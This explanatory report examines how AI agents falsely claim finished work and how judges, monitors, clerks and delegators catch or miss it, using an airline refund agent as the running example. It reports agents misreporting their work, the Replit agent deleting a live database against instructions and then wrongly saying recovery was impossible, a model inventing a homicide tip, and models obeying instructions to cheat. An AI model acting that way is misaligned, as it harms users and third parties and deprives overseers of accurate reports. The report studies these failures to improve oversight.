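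The judges also accepted failed patches more often when they came from stronger agents, even on the same tasks. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed patches, depending on the agent. A strong agent's failures probably look more like working code, but Li's data show only a correlation between agent strength and the acceptance rate.

This is a problem for anyone who uses a judge to decide whether to upgrade. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a later configuration set to make more effort, the true success rate fell by 0.4 percentage points, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol judged that it had risen by 8.0 and 9.6 points respectively. Correcting the judges' estimates with error rates measured on the older version raised the average error of such comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. When a vendor replaces its agent, the airline should expect its old estimate of d to be out of date and check a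 fresh sample against the database.

### Asking about steps instead of success

A judge does better with the right evidence and a narrower question. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a refund desk with a script that always handles cases correctly, then copies correct runs and adds one fault to each, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. In four of the six types of fault, the agent's reply to the customer is identical to the reply in the correct run.

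A small open model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of those four types, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. It was reacting to the kind of case rather than to the fault. An even smaller model, told to check every step, flagged 99% of all faulty runs and all 100 correct ones. A checker's detection rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how often it flags correct work.

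Given the full record and told to check each step against the written procedure, the first model flagged all 200 faults of those four types and none of the 100 correct runs. It caught only 18% of the promises that the agent had invented and added to its reply, and these are the faults closest to a false completion claim. The runs were short and scripted, with one fault each, which may be why the judge did so much better than Advani's.

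Dividing the question among several judges seems to help as well. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave each judge a different matter to assess, such as whether the agent followed its plan or called its tools properly. Together the judges found 267 of the 281 errors that experts had marked in a set of research runs, while a single general judge found at most 154. These figures don't include false alarms, which seven judges have more chances to raise than one. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues narrowed the judge's task further by giving it the list of unread files.

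### Judges that can look for themselves

A judge can miss facts that aren't in the record. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes an agent that emails a presentation to a group, as requested. The record looks like routine internal mail, and a judge that read it found no harm. A second judge looked up the group's members and found an address outside the company. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit for judges that watch a phone's screen. The best judge was right in 88% to 95% of runs, depending on the benchmark, but some errors came from changes that never appear on screen, such as a deleted database entry.

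The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses its title to mean a judge that gathers its own evidence, by opening files or querying a database. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this ability adds. They rebuilt the final state of each system and let two models inspect it before judging. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100.

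| Judge | Record only | With inspection | Database tasks: record only | Database tasks: with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |

The overall gain of about 13 points came largely from office documents. It was much smaller on database tasks, which are the closest to refunds. Even when GPT-5 mini could query the database, it did little better on these tasks than a judge that called every run a success. Such a judge would have an F1 of 66.7 if half the runs succeeded, and Shi and colleagues aimed for a roughly balanced set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 overall from the record alone, so a stronger model can make up for some of what it can't inspect.

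Access is therefore not enough, because the judge must also decide what to look up and interpret it correctly. A fixed program avoids both problems when someone can write the check in advance. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both kinds of checker on 120 computer tasks. A program that read the application's state agreed with human reviewers on 113, while a language-model judge that read the agent's record agreed on 95. For the refund, the airline knows which table to query and what should be in it, so it has little reason to let a model choose what to look up.

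### Correct results reached the wrong way

An outcome check also passes when an agent breaks a rule but the database still ends up correct. For example, the agent may cancel a booking without confirming that the customer is entitled to a refund, and the customer happens to be entitled to one.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas looked for such cases among runs that τ-bench had scored as successes. Besides getting the correct result, the agent had to follow the airline's or shop's policy, describe that policy accurately, actually do what it claimed to have done, report data correctly, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. GPT-5 judged the runs, given the policy, the expected actions and the full record.

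| Agent | Airline: correct result | Airline: correct and no violation | Retail: correct result | Retail: correct and no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 68% | 16% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 did better than Kimi-K2-Thinking on results alone, but worse once violations counted. Counting violations lowered consistency the most. GPT-5 got the right result in all four attempts at 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without a violation in only 24%.

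Forbidden actions were a minority of these violations. In the airline cases, they made up 24% to 35% of the errors, depending on the agent, and misstatements of the policy made up another 26% to 48%. Telling a customer the wrong rule is a fault, but it is different from moving money without permission, and the test does not distinguish between them. An airline using this method would want to count the two separately.

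The researchers checked 131 of the flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This is much better than Advani's judges did, perhaps partly because GPT-5 had specific rules to apply. The two results also measure different things, since checking only flagged runs shows how often a flag is right but not how many violations the judge missed.

### Teams in which nobody checks

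An orchestrator can add agents to check work, but having more agents may also reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

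In the standard team, a manager split the work into eight modules and gave each to a different agent. The team's programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for two weaker models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for people failing to act because others could. Each agent had one module to write, could truthfully report that module finished, and had no particular reason to run the finished program on real patients' records. Agents that noticed missed cases were more likely to ignore them, excuse them or leave them to somebody else.

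The researchers tried several remedies on this task and on a second one, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the standard team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with one named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
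| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The manager made one of the eight agents the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, this alone closed the average gap. Telling all eight agents that each was personally responsible, and that they should fix any safety problem wherever it came from, did not reliably work. Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably work either. The contrast suggests that the teams needed a particular agent responsible for the whole system, rather than more permission to fix things.

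The evidence for this mechanism is good for the sepsis task but weak for the recommender. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether some agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 for sepsis, but only from 12 to 10 for the recommender. Naming a lead also had almost no effect by itself for the recommender. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but not these behaviours, so the link between checking and safety could have other causes. The model that labelled the behaviours was also given each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

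When several agents share a cancellation, the airline could try a simple remedy. It could give one agent access to the booking, the refund and the message to the customer, and assign it to confirm at the end that all three agree.

### People as the last check

Most of these studies use human verdicts as their standard at some point, and people don't fully agree either. Li notes that two experts agreed on 89.3% of the 84 web-agent runs they both judged. Those experts were concentrating on the task, which a clerk who approves an agent's work all day may find harder to do. Psychologists studied this kind of work long before there were AI agents.

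In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers use a flight simulator in which an automatic monitor watched for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. When the volunteers also had to steer and manage fuel, those whose monitor had constant reliability, whether high or low, caught far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those whose monitor varied in reliability. When watching the monitor was their only job, they caught its misses very efficiently in either case, so the poor detection came from workload and settled habits of reliance together.

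Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found a similar effect in 1999. Volunteers with a computer aid noticed 59% of the events that the aid failed to report, while volunteers who had only the instruments noticed 97%. Some also followed wrong recommendations from the aid that contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable. Researchers call this tendency automation bias.

Language models' work is also hard for people to review because it is persuasive. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave reviewers a few minutes to judge models' answers. After the usual training on human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks, but reviewers accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. Li sees a counterpart of this effect in how judges' errors change from one agent version to the next.

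These volunteers weren't reading an agent's refund records, so the airline can't assume that its clerk would achieve the same rates. It can still calculate how the clerk's attention affects the whole system. If a filter flags 72% of false successes and the clerk recognises 90% of those, together they catch 65%. If a heavy workload lowers the clerk's rate to 60%, they catch 43%. Sending the clerk more flags may raise the filter's rate but lower the clerk's.

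The order in which the clerk sees things may matter too. Advani's annotators saw the rule's label only after giving their own. In *Beyond Task Completion*, the researchers were confirming verdicts that GPT-5 had already reached, which makes agreement easier. The clerk could record what the ledger shows before seeing the agent's message or the filter's verdict. The airline could also occasionally slip known false successes into the queue and count how many the clerk catches.

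## Evidence from real use

In the experiments, researchers set the tasks and knew the right results, so they could count false reports whether or not anyone had complained. Ordinary work has no such list of right results, so anyone studying it has to rely on people who caught a false report and left a record of it, such as an objection in a chat log, a post online or evidence to an official inquiry.

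### Twenty thousand coding sessions

Programmers were among the first to hand long tasks to AI agents, and some publish the chats with their code. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 of these chats from 1,639 software projects for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. In about three-fifths of them, the agent worked inside a code editor. In the rest, developers instructed it from a command line, where they tend to delegate larger tasks.

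The researchers looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection may only make sense alongside an earlier instruction, and it had to support every episode with quotations. A second pass discarded nearly half of the 29,896 candidates as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Two people read 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

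In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. That is about 3,640 episodes, or roughly 18 for every 100 sessions, though one session can contain several. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could count as more than one kind of problem.

In one session, a developer asked the agent to go through a task again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documents and code and run a check, and that all ten parts were in place. The developer's next message reported an error caused by a missing database column that the feature needed. The developer had asked for verification but received a second claim that the work was complete. Asking for the output of a specific test would have been safer.

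In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust, and the agent did harm that was hard to reverse in only 11. The low damage partly reflects how closely the developers were watching. Only 9.33% of the logged episodes show how the problem was resolved. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed it after the developer objected, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself unprompted.

### A growing share of a falling total

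Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent per developer message, while misreports made up a growing share of them. The number of misreports per message could still have fallen. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages and the share of misreports rose from 20% to 25%, developers would have caught 1.25 misreports per 100 messages instead of 2.

The rise in misreports as a share of episodes is also less certain than it looks. Command-line sessions became more common during the period, and misreports made up 26.66% of episodes there, compared with 20.36% in editors. A move from editors alone to an even mix would raise the overall share to 23.5% even if agents behaved as before in both settings. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in each, but neither rise was statistically significant. The shift to command-line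 sessions could also explain some of the fall in episodes, since those sessions had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in editor sessions.

The share of broken instructions rose significantly in both settings. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and messages that sound complete, because it is harder to measure whether a model reports honestly and follows a developer's particular rules. That would fit the specification gaming explanation of overclaiming, but chat logs can't confirm how the models were trained.

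### The false reports that nobody caught

This data includes an episode only if the developer objected in the chat, so it misses false reports that developers believed and those they noticed but corrected without complaint. The 3,640 misreports in the logs would represent about 7,300 in total if developers objected to 50% of false reports, and about 18,200 if they objected to 20%. The logs don't contain the information needed to estimate this share.

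The trend over time has the same problem. The rate of misreports in the logs is the rate at which agents make them multiplied by the share that developers catch. If agents misreport as often as before but developers catch half the share they used to, the logs will contain half as many misreports, and agents will seem to have improved.

The second pass may also have removed some real cases. About 4,900 of the discarded candidates were accusations that an agent had skipped work it might have done outside the chat log. Discarding them was reasonable, since the log couldn't show whether the agent had done the work.

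Researchers should be able to estimate s, because many of these projects are public. They could randomly sample completion claims that drew no objection, restore the code as it stood when each claim was made, and test whether the agent had done what it claimed. This would be slow, and Tang and colleagues studied only visible objections.

### What users post and what they remember

Online complaints cover a wider range of tools and tasks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for accounts of agents handling delegated work in ways their users had not expected. It excluded general grumbling and cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task. A language model found 6,623 qualifying failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

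In 679 of the failures (10.3%), the agent reported actions it never took. This was the fourth largest category. The largest, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed it. Another post, from a smaller category, describes a customer support agent whose owners judged it by how quickly it resolved tickets. It started marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. A vendor that an airline pays per closed case could also start closing cases too early.

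The 10.3% isn't a failure rate and can't be compared with Tang and colleagues' 22.58%. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and the model that read the posts missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the categories and reported whether the same thing had happened to them. How often a category appeared in Reddit complaints had almost no relation to the share of participants who had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03). Participants had also described a failure of their own before seeing any scenarios, and how often they described each category had almost no relation to experience either (correlation −0.06). Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery, 13 had encountered it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. An airline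 that asks its clerks whether they have seen any problems with the refund agent will therefore get a poor count. Asking about specific problems, with an example of each, should work better.

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The two ratings had a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories, so failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice. Agents bypassing security controls and agents reporting work they hadn't done were both rated serious and hard to notice.

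This is suggestive, but each category had only 14 to 17 raters. With 23 categories, the underlying correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and −0.8. The same people gave both ratings, and some may have judged a failure more serious because they imagined it going unnoticed. The raters also only predicted what they would notice, and the study didn't test those predictions.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Experience may be reassuring, but the difference may also arise because the experienced group includes only people who noticed the failure. Someone who never discovered their agent's false report would answer that it had never happened to them. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it shares the chat logs' main gap, since it misses failures that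 users never noticed.

### Approving without looking

Whether people catch false reports depends partly on whether they check. Coding agents usually ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of these requests. In February, it reported that new users switched the requests off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

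An approval rate of 93% doesn't show how many requests people read. If 95% of requests are harmless, someone who reads every request and always decides correctly will approve 95%, while someone who reads none may approve 100%. The share of harmful requests that people approve would be more useful, but neither report gives it. The figure for sessions without requests comes closer to measuring unreviewed action, because nobody in those sessions looks at an action before it happens.

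Experienced users still pay some attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to watch the work and step in when needed instead of approving each action. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of command-line sessions in which users interrupted the agent in 5% of interactions but objected to its output in 41% of turns. Only 44% of the code that agents wrote in those sessions remained in the version developers finally saved. Much of the checking therefore happens after the agent has acted. This works well for code, because developers can usually restore the previous version, but less well for refunds, because the money may already have gone to the wrong person.

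### The Post Office's Horizon system

Logs and surveys mostly record failures that waste a few hours of someone's time. The best sources on more serious harm are investigations of single cases, and the largest such case involved no AI. In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of these branches. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold, and when a branch held less, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. The Post Office prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

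In 2019 the High Court in London found that faults in the Post Office's Horizon system could make it show shortfalls that didn't exist, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

The subpostmasters could count their cash, but they could not examine how Horizon had arrived at its figure. The Post Office and Fujitsu were in a much better position to check. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. The Post Office could also see a pattern that no single branch could, a thousand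 convictions in 16 years, or more than one a week. That rate should have raised doubts about the system as well as the people.

The subpostmasters suffered the consequences. Some had to repay small sums they had never lost, and others went to prison, according to the Post Office Horizon Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives because of what had happened to them. The Post Office, which had relied on the system, paid much later. Its *We apologise unreservedly* puts total redress at more than £1.2 billion, paid to 9,100 people. In a statement on the inquiry's findings, the chairman of the Post Office (2025) admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters".

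Checking an agent's claims against the database would not have helped with Horizon, because the database itself was wrong. If the airline's ledger has a fault, every query will return the same error. The airline needs to reconcile its ledger regularly with records it doesn't produce, such as the payment processor's settlements, and to treat a customer's bank statement as evidence when it disagrees with the ledger. It should also investigate repeated complaints together. Many subpostmasters recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, which made each complaint look like one person's excuse.

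### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose customers write and run software on its website. He described what happened in posts on X. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. When he asked about getting the data back, the agent told him a rollback was impossible in this case, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

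Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The evidence for what the agent wrote about recovery comes from Lemkin's posts, which included screenshots of the conversation.

The agent's claim that the data could not be recovered was a false report of failure. Lemkin could check it by pressing a button, and Replit could check it against its backups. Lemkin lost time and some confidence in the product, and Masad offered him a refund. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

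This qualifies the idea, drawn from Townsend's model, that a delegator should spend most of its audit budget on claims of success. A mistaken report of failure can also lead to harmful actions, such as abandoning data or issuing a second refund, so the cost rule applies to reports of failure too.

Tang and colleagues' logs contain a similar case among the 11 with lasting damage. A developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent's change to the login system destroyed existing users' data. Its next set of changes would have deleted the accounts again, but the developer spotted this in an error message. In both cases the agent had enough access to destroy real data while working on something else. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Unlike checking the agent's reports, this separation limits the harm even when the agent ignores an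 instruction and nobody is watching.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, 2026, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a form for sending tips to the police.

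The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact details blank and submitted the form. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

An ordinary completion check would have missed the false statement, which was in the form's contents. The model did its task, which was to perform an example task on the page, and a log would correctly show that it had submitted the form. The form went to a police department that had no part in the delegation.

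The police had little reason to suspect a machine, although their website marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that nobody forwarded the tip to investigators and that the department learned of it only from Anthropic. Anthropic ran the test, so it was better placed to check, but it didn't discover the tip until September 28, 72 days later. It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), or on October 8, according to a note in Anthropic's report. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

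Little harm resulted, and Anthropic describes the impact of all the cases it found as minimal. With a less effective spam filter, however, detectives could have spent time on an invented witness, and the victim's family might have heard of a new lead. Anthropic chose to run the test, but the people harmed would have had no part in it.

A record therefore helps only if someone searches it for the right thing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the same difficulty with more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with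 signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found no other incident as severe. Anthropic published this on September 9, which was 19 days before it discovered the tip. A search for serious break-ins can easily miss the submission of a form that is open to the public.

Narrower permissions would have been more reliable than a list of prohibitions, which left everything else open. If the instructions had allowed the model only to read pages, and the software had enforced this by blocking submissions, nobody would have needed to foresee a murder tip. After the discovery, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

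### Comparing field evidence with the experiments

Each kind of field evidence answers a different question:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | What agents reported and how people responded, across thousands of cases | False reports that nobody challenged |
| Posts and surveys | What kinds of failure exist, and how users react to them | How common each kind is |
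| Investigated incidents | How a false statement got past everyone, and who paid for it | Whether the case is typical |

In the experiments, even capable models made false reports often enough that the absence of a recorded false report in the logs is weak evidence that an agent's reports were true. The logs also include thousands of false reports that developers caught during work nobody had designed as a test, so overclaiming is not limited to tasks built to provoke it.

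Both kinds of evidence also indicate that agents rarely catch their own mistakes. Few of the visible fixes in Tang and colleagues' sessions came without an objection from the developer, and Gurram's agents seldom noticed when a detail of their call had changed. The Replit agent wrongly said that recovery was impossible, and Wang and colleagues similarly found that some newer models describe finished work as unfinished. Chat logs may show fewer such errors, since a developer who believes that recovery is impossible has no reason to object.

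The evidence is less consistent on whether agents' reports are improving. Developers' own tests show large falls in dishonest summaries, but OverclaimBench found that recent models still hide skipped work. Tang and colleagues' logs can't settle the question because they don't consistently record which model was running, and a fall in complaints could mean either better agents or less careful users.

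Applying the coding evidence to refunds requires some caution. A developer can often run a new feature within minutes of hearing that it works, as the one with the missing database column did. The airline's customer may wait a week for a refund before suspecting anything, and may then blame the bank. If people catch more false reports when they are better able to check, as Advani's telecom results hint, developers catch a larger share than airline customers would. An airline that waits for complaints would then underestimate the problem by more than the coding logs do.

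## Experiments on people who delegate

An airline may be too busy to check for false reports from its agent, but it also has a reason not to check if the agent saves it money by closing cases early. Several experiments have tested whether delegating makes people less honest, and whether others still hold them responsible for what a delegate does. Most of these experiments paid volunteers small sums or asked them to judge invented cases.

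### Handing over an unfair decision

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. The delegator could split 20 points equally, or keep 9, give 9 to a potential delegate, and give 1 to each of two receivers. The delegator could also hand this choice to the delegate, who then had to make it. Afterwards one receiver, picked at random, could give up a point to take up to seven from the other players. A point was worth 3 Swiss francs, or about $2.40 at the time.

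| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the delegator | Points taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The delegator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The delegate chose it, in a version where the delegator could only be fair or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| A die chose it, in a version where the delegator could hand the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

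Delegating to a person cut the delegator's punishment for an unfair split by 69%. Most of the punishment went to the delegate instead, even when the delegator could get the larger payoff only by delegating. Players took advantage of this, with 56% of delegators handing over the choice when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when they couldn't. In a version with ten rounds and changing groups, receivers didn't become harder on delegators as they gained experience, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

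Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. On these figures, it would have lost that advantage only if receivers had taken about 4.1 points from the delegator after an unfair result, almost as much as they took from someone who made the unfair choice directly. A rule that holds delegators accountable therefore removes the temptation to delegate only if they are penalized almost as heavily as people who choose unfairly themselves.

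Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments by how much each player raised the chance of an unfair split. Let p be that chance before anyone moves, and b the chance that the delegate will choose the unfair split. If b is larger than p, the delegator's share of the responsibility is

(b − p) / (1 − p),

and the delegate has the rest. In the experiment b was about 0.40 and p about 0.39, so delegating barely changed the odds and the delegator's share was about 2%. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on the outcome or on the players' intentions. The receivers were still less forgiving than the formula, since delegators took about a quarter of the punishment that fell on the pair.

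Delegators shift blame less easily when they make the decision themselves and only have someone else announce it. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott found that when a spokesperson delivered an unfair decision and there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more. The spokespeople were human, but an airline that has a chatbot announce its refusals shouldn't assume that customers will blame the chatbot.

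### Asking for profit instead of asking for lies

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who could gain by lying. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. Some participants made the reports themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it.

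| What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Picked one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a second experiment where participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did.

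Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes rules for the machine has to enter something like "if the roll is 2, report 6", which is plainly an instruction to lie. Someone who turns the dial can make the same money by asking only for profit, which is an ordinary thing to want, and leaving the machine to produce the false reports. Similarly, an airline manager who would never write "mark unpaid refunds as paid" might comfortably write "resolve as many cases as possible".

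The 15% probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a random setting would have counted as honest 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues got the same main findings when they analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of these categories. The drop from 95% to 75%, which the researchers hadn't expected, is harder to explain by vagueness because the rules were explicit.

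Ordinary written instructions produced less cheating than the dial. When participants wrote to the delegate in their own words, they classed 25% of their instructions as requests to cheat, about the same as with explicit rules. Independent raters classed 40% that way, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating, so some writers may have hinted at cheating without admitting it. Writers could be vague but still had to put the request into words, whereas dial users only had to select the profit goal. A vendor's control panel with a slider for "resolution rate" would be more like the dial than like written instructions.

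### Delegates that do as they are told

Köbis and colleagues then passed the written instructions to 975 people and to language models. They repeated the experiment with a tax task, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. The Red Cross received 35% of the declared amount. In the two tasks, human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying. The models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

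People asked for about as much cheating from machines as from other people. In the tax task, they intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human delegate to declare 85.0%. Most of the extra dishonesty therefore came from the machines' compliance. A clerk who refuses to close unpaid cases also warns the airline that something is wrong, and the airline loses that warning if software complies instead.

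Köbis and colleagues tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting the task's results, placed after the user's instructions, worked best. A general reminder about honesty and fairness was less effective, though it is easier to apply everywhere. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2023 or 2024. Current models may refuse more often, but this doesn't affect the results for the dial, which measure what people asked for.

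A compliant delegate also increases the delegator's share of the responsibility under Bartling and Fischbacher's formula. If the delegate had chosen the unfair split 98% of the time and delegators had behaved as before, p would have been about 0.71 and the delegator's share 93%. By this measure, a person who delegates a profitable lie to a machine that almost never refuses keeps nearly all of the responsibility.

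### Whom people blame when a machine is involved

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had participants solve puzzles and then decide whether their own result or a delegate's would determine another person's pay. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm programmed to perform about as well as the participants. When the delegate did badly, the person affected treated delegators significantly better if they had used the algorithm than if they had used a human.

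This seems to conflict with the Zurich experiment, where delegating to a die shielded people less than delegating to another person did. But the Zurich delegators profited from the unfair split, while the delegators in Feier and colleagues' experiment gained nothing when the other person lost. People may be more willing to forgive someone for relying on a machine when that person seems to be honestly trying to get the task right.

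The wording of an instruction also affects whom observers blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports how participants assigned blame in cases where a person and an AI system rob banks by hacking. When one told the other to hack bank accounts, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. When the instruction was only to make money, they put more blame on whoever decided to hack, including when that was the AI. A vague instruction can therefore make it easier for a delegator to ask for profit and shift blame to the machine afterwards.

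A person assigned to supervise the machine is relieved of less blame. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used stories in which a pedestrian died in an accident involving a car with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. Participants put more blame on the driver who had made a mistake if only one had, but when both had, they blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, by between 2.6 and 17.5 points on a 100-point scale. For exactly the same action, a machine that was the main driver got 68 points of blame when its backup was also a machine and 57 when the backup was human.

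For example, if the airline's agent fails to issue a refund and a clerk approves the closed case, the clerk is likely to get more of the blame than the agent, even if the workload made the error hard to catch.

People may also blame themselves more when they work with an AI than with another person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked participants to imagine approving bank loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then found that the team had discriminated against applicants, without showing who was at fault. Participants gave themselves 41 of 100 points of responsibility when their partner was a colleague and 48 when it was an AI. In two later experiments the difference was about 10 points. Participants who judged somebody else's team also put more responsibility on the human when the partner was an AI.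 They saw the AI as less free to make its own decisions, which statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect in the experiment that measured it.

However, these participants lost nothing by accepting responsibility. Feier and colleagues cite a game by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people who shared a decision about money with a machine did not feel significantly more or less responsible than people who shared it with another person. The behavior of Köbis and colleagues' participants shows that willingness to accept blame in an imagined case may be a poor predictor of how people act when they can make money.

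### Blame that reaches the victim

For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented lawsuits. In one, a restaurant owner gave an AI agent the password to a server he shared with a neighbour, with a vague instruction to fix his slow website. The agent found the server full, assumed that orders more than a week old no longer mattered, and deleted them without asking. Most of the deleted data belonged to the neighbour, who lost $100,000.

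Jurors could divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that provided the AI, and the AI itself. In this case, 37% of them gave some fault to the AI. One juror gave it 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first". The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

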